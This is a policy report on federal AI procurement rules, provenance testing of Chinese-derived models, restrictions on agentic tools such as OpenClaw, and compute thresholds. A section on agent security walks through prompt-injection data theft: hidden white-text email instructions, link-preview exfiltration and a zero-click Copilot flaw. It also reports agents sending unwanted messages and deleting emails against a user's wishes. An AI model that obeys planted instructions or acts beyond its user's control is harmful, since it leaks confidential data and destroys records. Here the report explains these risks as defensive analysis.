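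An example shows how the versions differ. Suppose an American company downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer other than DeepSeek. It trains the model further in Ohio to answer questions about federal travel rules, keeps the new parameters secret and runs them on servers in Virginia. It offers the travel assistant to agencies through a GSA contract. The agencies' questions never leave the United States, and the Chinese developer cannot alter the American copy. But most of the assistant's general ability comes from parameters that a Chinese company produced.

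### March: only American AI

GSA's March draft defined American AI in one line as AI "developed and produced in the United States", so the company could argue that it had developed its travel assistant in Ohio. It had a weaker argument under the draft's ban on foreign-made components, because the Chinese model is a component of the assistant on any ordinary reading. Jenner & Block read the ban the same way in *AI for GSA Contractors*. The draft therefore excluded the assistant.

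The draft was much harder to apply to products that most people would call American. Baker Botts described a typical one, in which an American company develops the model, workers in Kenya label the training data, research labs around the world contribute open-source components, and a factory in Taiwan makes the chips. The draft set no minimum share of foreign work and did not explain what counted as a component. Its definition had so little detail that Crowell & Moring told clients the draft didn't contain one. Under a literal reading, one software library maintained by a German university could have disqualified a product. Officials would presumably have overlooked most such cases, but a seller could only guess which ones.

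Older purchasing rules are less strict about mixed origins. In PubKGroup's *GSA Rolls Out New Standard AI Clause*, government contracts lawyer Stephen Bacon says the draft went beyond existing federal sourcing standards. Under the Trade Agreements Act, for example, agencies can buy many products from countries that have trade agreements with the United States. A product made from foreign parts also counts as American if work in the United States "substantially transformed" it into a new article with a different name, character or use. The travel assistant has a new name and a narrower use, but it would be hard to say whether a few weeks of further training changed its character. The older test wouldn't have settled the example, but the company could have used it to argue that the assistant was American, and the official could have consulted precedents.

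### June: as much American AI as possible

The June draft, published with GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that met certain criteria. OMB's 2025 memo on buying AI, which the March draft cited for its definition, had also spoken of maximizing American AI and not of excluding everything else. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe the criteria, which a model had to meet together:

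- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model. Companies under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government, such as China's, play no part in developing or operating the core model, the data storage or the components that generate output.
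- Any foreign components are incidental, for example open-source software or published research, and bring no security risk or foreign control with them.

The travel assistant does well on data, because only the American company holds the agencies' questions. It probably fails on development, because the downloaded model is the core of the product and can't be called incidental. Its best chance of passing depends on how an official interprets "influence". One official could reason that Chinese law gives the government influence over every company in China, while another might want evidence that the government had influenced this one.

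The new criteria were kinder to other products:

| Product | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| The travel assistant | Excluded | Probably fails the criteria, but an agency might still be able to buy it |
| An American company's own model, run with a German software library | Excluded if officials read the text literally | Meets the criteria if the library is incidental and safe |
| A French company's model on American servers | Excluded | Fails, because a French company developed it, but France is not an adversary |
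| An American open-weight model that a Chinese company has trained further | Excluded | Probably fails, because a Chinese company helped to develop the core model |

The draft did not ban models that failed the criteria, but it was vague about when contractors could use them. Suppose a contractor sends 80% of an agency's requests to an American model and 20% to the travel assistant, which handles travel questions equally well for $100,000 a year less. The contractor could use the American model for everything, so in one sense it has not maximized its use of American models. But the draft's summaries don't specify how much more an American model must cost before a contractor may use another. Two contracting officers could reasonably disagree about whether this arrangement complies, and the contractor would learn its own officer's view only after signing.

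The draft's rules on suppliers posed a much firmer obstacle. They sorted suppliers into four roles and required the contractor to pass a set of duties down to each. One role was the "LLM Developer", which Crowell & Moring describes as whoever designs, trains or makes available the foundational model. For the travel assistant, that includes the Chinese company. The seller would have had to get the company to accept the duties or sign a statement that it had met them. A company that puts a model online for anyone to download may never have heard of the seller and has no reason to sign anything. The assistant could therefore pass the lenient test of origin and still be ineligible because the Chinese company had not signed.

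Publishers of American open-weight models could be just as hard to reach, which is why Nvidia objected that the clause would shut open models out. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move towards "risk-based foreign-ownership screening" but called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. ACT wanted GSA to go further and replace its absolute wording on foreign components and security risk with a standard based on NIST's framework for managing risk. The criticism was fair, because no software component is entirely free of security risk and a seller could not know that a promise of "no security risk" was true.

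### October: open models and government data

Under GSA's final clause, the lack of a signature from the Chinese developer is no longer an obstacle. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA deleted the developer, operator, integrator and service-provider roles. Contractors now pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the Chinese developer never sees that data.

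The clause still has requirements on a model's "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control", in Wiley's words. Wiley summarizes these requirements but doesn't quote the test a model has to pass. If GSA kept the June criteria, the travel assistant still has the same problem with its core model.

The clause treats open AI in a new way. GSA made one exception for fully open models, which does not cover open-weight models, and another for open-LLM components, meaning free software in source-code form that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. Contractors do not have to pass down the requirements on origin and control for either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly distinguishes open-source models that release their training data from models that release only their weights.

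If outsiders can inspect the training data and repeat parts of the training, they depend less on trusting the developer, so the developer's nationality matters less. Researchers can search the data for suspicious patterns even when it runs to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read. With an open-weight model, the buyer has only the finished parameters and can't make these checks.

The definitions fit the travel assistant awkwardly, though. The downloaded model is open-weight, but the assistant is not open in any of the three senses because the American company kept its new parameters secret. If the company published them, the assistant would become open-weight but still get no exception. The company cannot make it fully open because it never had the Chinese developer's training data.

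The exception also only relieves a contractor of imposing certain duties on others. It does not by itself allow the contractor to use any fully open model it likes. Will notes that the prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. Most publishers of downloadable models never handle government data, so they aren't subcontractors. The exception probably matters most when a subcontractor runs a fully open model on the government's behalf.

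Alongside these rules, GSA kept the government's power to test the model and suspend its use. Officials could, for example, ask the travel assistant the same question about hotel costs for trips to Ottawa and Taipei and compare the answers. That test would give them better evidence of political bias in this product than its origins would. Even an entirely American assistant can be suspended after a bad result.

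The testing power also has a definition problem, because the government may look for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, does not know what that phrase means and worries that officials could use it against content they dislike. Both drafts let the government keep its test questions and methods secret, so a seller could have trouble finding out how officials interpreted the phrase.

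### What the looser wording cost

GSA responded to the lawyers' complaint about global supply chains by allowing incidental foreign components, and to Nvidia's complaint about data by limiting which suppliers take on duties. Using an open-source library in a federal product is now much less risky than it was under the March draft. But the changes also made the rules less certain for products like the travel assistant, which the March draft excluded and the later criteria leave to judgement.

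A seller that is unsure whether a model counts as foreign risks making a false claim to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits one can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Baker Botts warned that under the March draft every invoice might count as a false claim, even if an upstream supplier caused the breach. Suppose the travel company bills $50,000 a month for a year after wrongly certifying that its assistant is American. If a court treated the whole $600,000 as the government's loss, the company could owe $1.8 million before penalties. Employees who know of a breach can bring such cases themselves, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 of them in the 2025 financial year.

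The risk is smaller for a company that made honest enquiries, since the act covers knowing or reckless falsehoods but not innocent mistakes. The breach must also matter to the government's decision to pay. Baker Botts cites a 2018 case in which a court found that a breach of country-of-origin rules did not matter, because the government had kept buying after it knew of the breach. Even so, a small company may drop a Chinese model that the clause would have allowed, to avoid a dispute. Vague criteria can then unintentionally exclude nearly as many models as a ban would.

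Contractors also complained that they could not get the information they would have to certify. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that most contractors build on models they don't own. The big providers offer standard terms that customers cannot change, and they don't sign statements for individual contracts. The June draft gave contractors 30 days after an award to certify whether an LLM had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. According to the coalition, providers typically do not tell their customers this.

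That question was in some ways better than the one about nationality. The developer of the travel assistant's original model had to train it to follow Chinese content rules, which is a direct reason to check its answers for political bias. But the seller of an American model that Europeans also use would have to answer "yes" too if the model had been configured to comply with the EU's AI Act, as it may have been. An official would learn little from a "yes" without also asking which law it referred to and what had changed.

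The coalition proposed that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of the companies it accepts. One office would then decide each hard case once, and contractors could look up the result. This would restore much of the certainty of the March draft without its crude definition. But a list of companies would not settle the travel assistant case unless GSA also decided whose model it was. GSA would need to list particular models and say whether a product built on a listed model is acceptable.

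GSA could also use ownership as the test, which would be easier to check because companies have records of who owns their shares, whereas nobody keeps a register of where a model was "developed". The US programme for exporting packages of American AI requires any company that owns the intellectual property in a model to be at least 51% owned and controlled by US persons, and bars ownership or control by a country of concern. But an ownership test is hard to apply to the travel assistant, because the American company owns its additions while the Chinese developer owns the original and has licensed it to the world. The export programme has a separate provision for open-weight models, which suggests that its drafters anticipated this problem.

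The terms may change again, because GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments. It issued the final clause as a deviation from its regulation so that contracting officers could use it immediately. A company choosing a base model today has to interpret the current clause and guess what the next version will require.

### Products with a Chinese model inside

The travel assistant is hypothetical, but American companies have built products the same way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models and urges policymakers to study how people deploy them.

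The best-documented American case involves Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. In March 2026 the company released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning a Chinese base model in its announcement. Within a day or so, a user noticed that the service's name for the model included a reference to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi, and a co-founder said leaving this out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor's use was authorized.

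An employee of Cursor added that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If origin depended on computation, Composer 2 would be about three-quarters American. It would have been unacceptable under GSA's March draft, which ruled out any foreign component. Under the June criteria, officials would have had to decide whether the Kimi base was still the "core" if it accounted for only a quarter of the computation. Computation is a poor measure of influence because a small amount of early training can shape behavior that a lot of later training doesn't change.

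An earlier case shows that buyers may have little evidence of a model's origin. In October 2025 the American company Cognition released a coding model, SWE-1.5, and said it had started from a leading open-source model, but did not name that model. Users suspected it was one of Z.ai's GLM models, partly because SWE-1.5's output sometimes identified it as GLM. Users of Cursor's first Composer model, released the same month, had noticed it reasoning in Chinese.

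Clues like these are worth following up, but they prove little. Models learn their names from text, and the internet is full of text by and about other models. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, though a Chinese company built it. A model may reason in Chinese because its developer trained it on Chinese data, even if the base model isn't Chinese. The name in Cursor's service was better evidence because the company's own engineers had presumably written it, but buyers can't count on finding such a name.

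### What tests of ancestry can show

A buyer that has a model's parameters can tell much more reliably whether the model was derived from another, because a derived model's parameters began as a copy of its parent's. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so two models trained separately have unrelated parameters even if they learned from the same text.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. A neural network's internal units can be put in a different order without changing what the network does, in the way that a spreadsheet gives the same totals if someone rearranges its rows. The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original order should be no more similar than the shuffled ones. With T shuffled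 copies, of which k are at least as similar as the original, the chance of so close a match between unrelated models is at most

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies matches as well as the original, the p-value is 0.01. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that shared an ancestor. They also developed a version of the test for models whose makers have rearranged or altered the parameters. This version works well in practice but does not give an exact probability.

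An agency that buys a hosted service can examine only the model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same prompts, count how often they continue the text in the same way, and compare that agreement with the agreement between unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80% to 90% of those derived from another model, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. These results are good enough to justify questioning a seller but not cancelling a contract, since up to one accusation in ten was wrong. The study also covered only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a commercial service adds instructions and filters that could disguise the resemblance.

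Both methods compare the travel assistant with a specific model, so a tester can check it against Kimi, GLM and every other public model, but not against an unreleased one. Comparing parameters also fails if the American company used a Chinese model's answers but not its parameters.

A test can also identify a model's parent correctly without settling whether the model legally counts as foreign. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models made by training other developers' open-weight models on R1's answers. Some of them started from Meta's Llama. A comparison of parameters would trace the Llama-based models to an American company, although a Chinese company had trained them to reason and published them. The March draft would have excluded them because DeepSeek helped develop them, but a buyer who relied on the ancestry test would have thought they were American.

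For most purchases, asking the company that did the further training would be easier than testing the model's ancestry. The company knows which model it downloaded and can name the publisher and version in one line of a bid. The June draft came close to requiring this, because contractors had to disclose every LLM they used and every company in the four supplier roles, including the developer of the foundational model. GSA has since dropped those roles. An agency can still ask in its own invitation to bid, require an update whenever the answer changes, and save the ancestry tests for answers that look doubtful. The agency would then know that the travel assistant began as a Chinese model, though it would still have to decide whether that made the assistant foreign.

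## Can a ban on agentic tools be drawn and kept?

A ban on agentic tools applies whoever made the model, so officials don't have to trace its origin, but they do have to decide when a chatbot becomes an agent. In *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff from the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, Aubrey Wilson defines an agent as software that can carry out a task or a whole workflow without a person involved at every step. Wilson distinguishes embedded agents from autonomous ones. An embedded agent, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word, helps with one task at a time while the user is at the keyboard. An autonomous agent can manage an inbox and send replies while the user is away.

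Wilson writes that no parliament, including the US House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use by spring 2026. But the Senate had approved Copilot that March, including as a sidebar in Word and Excel, so Wilson's statement is correct only if "agents" means autonomous ones. A ban on "agents" that didn't define the word would leave staff unsure whether they could use the sidebar.

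### The Senate's limit on access

The Senate gave chatbots access to its data in stages. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate allowed three chatbots in 2023 for research and evaluation or for use with non-sensitive data. An unpublished October 2025 framework then created separate tiers for tools that handle non-sensitive data and those that handle official Senate data. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were the first tools approved for official data.

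404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the text of the approval memo. According to the memo's "Important Note", Copilot Chat has access only to the Senate data that staff put in a prompt, and does not search drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. In September, NPR reported that Senate policy bars AI tools that can reach internal drives, email or other Senate systems on their own.

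The Senate has not published that policy, but the memo suggests some of the reasons. It emphasizes that data shared with Copilot stays in a secure government cloud, under the same controls as other Senate data. An aide who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot also chooses what the model sees, whereas a tool that searches files on its own might use a confidential one that the aide had forgotten about or should never have been able to open.

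Staff lose some convenience under the Senate's policy. If a senator asks what the office has told constituents about farm loans over the past two years, an assistant with access to the shared drive could find the letters and summarize them in minutes. Under the policy, an aide has to find the letters, remove personal details and paste in the text. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that the Senate advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information into AI tools, so the aide would have to remove those details anyway.

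Chatbots are still useful without this access. One House press secretary estimates that using Claude for jobs such as finding local reporters' contact details saves three or four hours a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). None of the work described requires a connection to internal systems.

The policy applies to a product's version and settings as well as its name. Microsoft also sells a version of Copilot that searches a customer's email and files. A staff member who knows only that "Copilot" is on the approved list could easily assume both versions are acceptable.

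### The House's rules on data and tasks

The House mainly regulates what staff do with AI. It banned Copilot in 2024 and adopted it in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). ExecutiveGov reports that under a policy that took effect in August 2024, the House's administrative office assesses tools and a committee approves them for defined uses. Any House employee can propose a tool, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024).

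Staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. A manager must approve more sophisticated uses, such as drafting letters to constituents. Current guidance prohibits staff from using AI to generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, and from entering constituents' information into it.

The House rules and the Senate's limit on access prevent different mistakes. A House aide who pastes a constituent's medical letter into an ordinary chatbot breaks the House rules, even though the chatbot has taken no action. An agent that rearranges a public events calendar might break none of them. The House rules address the harms that Congress worries about more directly, but they depend heavily on staff restraint because nobody can easily stop an aide from pasting a letter. The Senate's limit is easier to enforce because its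 technical staff can block a connection to the email system.

The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found nobody who knew of either chamber of Congress formally disciplining someone for breaking its AI rules. Most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules, and the chambers rely largely on people reporting their colleagues or themselves to detect violations. One Republican aide had exported years of text messages and phone contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters, which updates itself after each conversation. A rule about which tools may connect to congressional systems would not have prevented this, because the aide supplied the data from a phone.

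Individual offices can be stricter. Wilson told Tews in *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026) that some members had banned AI from their offices completely. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office allows it but requires training, bars staff from using it to produce finished speeches, and makes unannounced checks. Such checks are easier in an office where the senator knows the staff than across a whole chamber.

Slow approvals also make personal accounts more tempting. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that reviews of new technology often took more than a year and that some requests never received a formal response. Since July 2026, the House has offered staff an alternative, a secure environment where they can build their own tools with help from technical experts (Committee on House Administration,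 *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline*, 2026). Staff have begun work on tools that manage schedules, summarize bills and monitor the House floor.

The executive branch has gone much further than the Senate in adopting agents. In about five weeks during spring 2026, Defense Department staff created more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents, which they were authorized to use for unclassified work. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Internal Revenue Service was also introducing agents in several divisions. These deployments show that the Senate's caution is not general US government policy, though they are not evidence that agents are safe.

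### China's notices on OpenClaw

China's restrictions concerned one agentic tool, OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed. It can clear a user's inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights. Users send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it needs unusually broad access to their data. It came out in November 2025 and spread through China so quickly that people called using it "raising lobsters", after its mascot.

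In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* describes the notices from the accounts of people who asked to remain anonymous, and they differed considerably:

- Some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, and on personal phones that used the employer's network. One person said that a ban also covered the families of military personnel.
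- Others required only prior approval.
- Several told staff who had already installed related apps to inform their superiors, who would arrange security checks and possibly removal.

Requiring prior approval lets an organization allow OpenClaw for one job on a separate computer while keeping it off machines that hold customer records. But if nobody at the organization can judge the requests, it will probably refuse them all, which amounts to a ban.

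Banning software by name can also leave it unclear whether renamed or adapted versions are covered. OpenClaw had previously been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had released their own adaptations. A notice that named only OpenClaw would have left employees to guess whether it covered MiniMax's version, MaxClaw, which could present much the same danger.

#### Subsidies for the same software

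While state offices were receiving these notices, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The notices protected data on state computers, while the subsidies were meant to attract start-ups and jobs. A city can, without contradiction, pay a company to develop an agent and keep the current version away from its tax records. But the policies conflict if the start-ups had hoped to sell their agents to state banks.

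Through the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the central government also advised people who continued to use OpenClaw to install only the latest official version, give it as few permissions as possible and limit its exposure to the internet. It told them not to run OpenClaw from an administrator account or turn off its activity logs, and warned that connecting a messaging app could give OpenClaw excessive power to read, change and delete files. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, regulators required companies to restrict access to sensitive data and banned unprotected use in finance and other key industries.

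#### Later measures and other countries

Later Chinese measures dealt with how to use such software safely. On March 31 a standards committee began a two-week consultation on guidelines for "openclaw-type intelligent agents", a term that could also cover MaxClaw (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice*, 2026). On April 17 the national cyber emergency team issued advice on secure deployment (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*, 2026). *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes three regulatory developments in July, one of them about agents, as part of a move from broad principles towards more detailed rules based on risk. The government could adopt all of these measures and still keep its office bans.

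There is little public evidence about how well state employees obeyed the notices. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale sites were charging to uninstall the software. This suggests many users wanted to remove it, but they may not have been state employees. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that agentic tools were spreading faster than Chinese regulators could respond, even though those regulators usually act very quickly.

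The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had already banned OpenClaw by early February 2026, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). On February 12, the Dutch data protection authority warned organizations with sensitive data about OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, and left them to decide what to do. It issued the warning because users were giving the software full access to their computers, including email and files, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a trojan horse for hackers* (2026).

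### Why the combination is dangerous

An attacker can steal documents through an AI tool only if the tool can access private data, reads something the attacker has written, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose an assistant can read an aide's inbox and shared drive and can also send email. A stranger sends the aide a message with an instruction, written in white text on a white background, to find the latest draft bill and forward it to an outside address. When the aide later asks for a summary of new mail, the model receives the request and the stranger's message as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell which words to obey. It may therefore open the draft and send it. The aide has permitted the assistant to read mail, open files and send messages, so the computer system would treat each step as normal.

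Removing any one of the three conditions stops this theft. If the assistant cannot open private files or mail, it has nothing secret to send. If it reads only documents that the office wrote, the stranger cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the draft stays in the office.

Developers can instead train a model to ignore hidden instructions, but even a low failure rate is dangerous when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

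1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each message with a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can easily vary the wording. Removing the model's ability to send information out prevents data theft even if the model follows every hidden instruction.

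That ability can be hard to recognize. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber team, says in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* that private data can leak as the agent generates its answer, even if the user never clicks a link. For example, a hidden instruction may make the agent write a link whose address contains text from a private file. If the messaging app automatically fetches a preview of the link, it sends that text to the attacker's server.

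Something similar could have happened with a mainstream office product. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in the version of Copilot that searches email and files. An attacker could make Copilot leak information from a user's files by sending one email, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. This is good evidence for the Senate's limit, because the version of Copilot that the Senate approved does not search email on its own.

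The combination explains data theft but not every danger from agents. One user reported that OpenClaw sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. An AI security employee at Meta could not stop the agent from deleting a large number of emails, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*. Agents can make mistakes like these without an attacker, so a rule that only prevents leaks would still allow an agent to delete an office's records.

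A ban on all tools that run on their own also covers harmless ones. Wilson describes Capitol Wire, an automated service that a House communications director built without knowing how to code. It watches two official House websites, alerts staff to updates and summarizes bills. The ban would cover it because it runs on its own, but it reads only public pages and so has no confidential documents to leak.

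### Four products that test the definition

The broadest ban would cover every AI system that takes actions. The Senate's policy covers a smaller class, since it depends on whether a tool can reach Senate systems on its own. They treat four kinds of product differently:

| Product | Ban on AI that takes actions | The Senate's limit on access | Can private data, untrusted content and an outside channel come together? |
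|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Banned if a search counts as an action | Allowed | Yes, if the user pastes in private text |
| Assistant that reads email and drafts replies but cannot send them | Banned, because it opens messages | Banned | Only if it has a hidden channel, such as a link preview |
| Coding tool in an isolated environment | Banned | Allowed | No, if the environment holds no private data and has no connection |
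| Approved chatbot that an update connects to email | Banned | Banned | Yes |

The chatbot with web search looks the least like an agent, but it can still leak data. Suppose an aide pastes in a confidential memo and asks the chatbot to check its figures online. A web page could contain an instruction to add the memo's first paragraph to a web address and open it. If the chatbot does so, the owner of that address receives the paragraph. The Senate's limit does not prevent this, since the aide supplied the memo. The supplier could prevent it by having the chatbot read stored copies of web pages instead of contacting each website.

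A person has to press "send" before the drafting assistant's reply can leave the office. The Senate excludes the assistant anyway because it reads email on its own. Another office might reasonably accept it if the software showed drafts as plain text and never fetched links or images. The person is a weaker safeguard with 80 drafts to approve in a day, and could easily miss a private detail in one of them.

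The coding tool takes the most actions of the four. It may spend an hour writing a program, running it and fixing errors, but it cannot leak anything confidential if its environment contains no private files and has no internet connection. Staff would still have to check its code before using it elsewhere. A ban on all agentic tools would exclude this product, while a loosely drafted exception for "chatbots" would let the riskier web-search tool through.

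An update can turn an approved chatbot into an agent without changing its name, for example by connecting it to email and calendars. A ban based on the word "agentic" would then prohibit the product, but someone at the office has to notice the change for the ban to be enforced. Wilson's testimony recommends a faster review for minor updates to approved products. An update that gives a chatbot access to the inbox should not qualify, even if the supplier describes it as minor.

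The office's technical staff can also set the email system to refuse the connection, even if the chatbot offers it. This gives the Senate's approach an advantage over a ban that depends on reading product descriptions. The email setting does not block functions that run entirely on the supplier's servers, such as a browser that the chatbot uses to fill in forms on other websites.

### Limiting what any tool may reach

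A permission-based rule limits what every AI tool may read, change and send, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. China's advice to give OpenClaw minimum permissions follows this approach. New South Wales took the same approach in non-binding guidance published for its public sector in October 2025, which calls for each agent to have defined limits on its authority and a named person accountable for it, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*.

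Meta proposed a more exact version, the "Agents Rule of Two", in the same month. Within one session, an agent may do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three must work under human supervision. An office could therefore let an assistant read outside email and private files, as long as it could not send, delete or change anything by itself.

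A rule that limits a product's connections is still a category rule, since officials can apply it without examining the model. But the agency controls those connections. Its administrators can look up which folders a supplier's product can open, even if they have no way of knowing which model the product came from. The rule also remains useful when the model is easy to fool, because it does not rely on the model to refuse.

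Permissions take work to set up. A tool with the same access as the employee who uses it may reach thousands of files that the employee has never needed. Administrators would have to narrow that access before connecting the tool, and to do so they would have to decide what each job requires. This brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a ban avoids.

Administrators also have to consider tools together. Suppose one assistant reads outside email and saves summaries in a shared folder, but cannot send anything. Another reads that folder and the office's private files, and can send messages. If a summary includes an instruction that a stranger hid in an email, the second assistant may follow it. Administrators who assumed everything in the shared folder was trustworthy could have found each tool acceptable on its own.

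Human approval has limits too. If an agent asks permission 200 times a day and the employee spends two seconds on each request, the employee reviews a full day's work in under seven minutes. It would be better to let the agent take harmless actions freely and ask permission only for a few others, such as emailing a new outside address or deleting more than ten files.

A ban is easier to justify for software like OpenClaw, which employees can install themselves and give full access to a computer. In March 2026 a Chinese bank could block the program on its office machines much faster than it could work out safe settings for every employee. Banning a hosted assistant would sacrifice more of its benefits than necessary if the bank's administrators could already control which records it reads and where it sends information. Neither a ban nor these controls would do much about an employee who copies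 the bank's documents into an agent on a home computer.

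## Do compute thresholds catch the right models?

Limiting what an office's AI tools may access protects that office's files, but it doesn't stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Regulators who worry about harm on that scale want to examine the most capable models, and they need an easy way to identify them. At least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by May 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. The European Union and three American states narrow the field by the amount of computation used in training.

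### Estimating a model's training computation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token of text, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

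DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported the figures needed for the estimate. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

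The training compute of DeepSeek's V3 is a third of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and about a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold. An official who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with far less compute than the level at which the EU presumes that a model is dangerous. Many governments restrict DeepSeek by name, but most of those restrictions concern where users' documents go, and a model of any size can run on a server in China. The threshold also misses V3's performance. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it used, and Epoch AI estimates that Llama took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, more than 11 times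 as much as V3.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At 40% of full speed, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 13,000 such chips ten weeks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests that regulators compare the two estimates to check what a developer declares.

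Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate when a developer publishes neither set of figures. Epoch AI then estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore depends on developers to report honestly, or on cloud companies to confirm how much computing power they rented out.

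### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The notice is due before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

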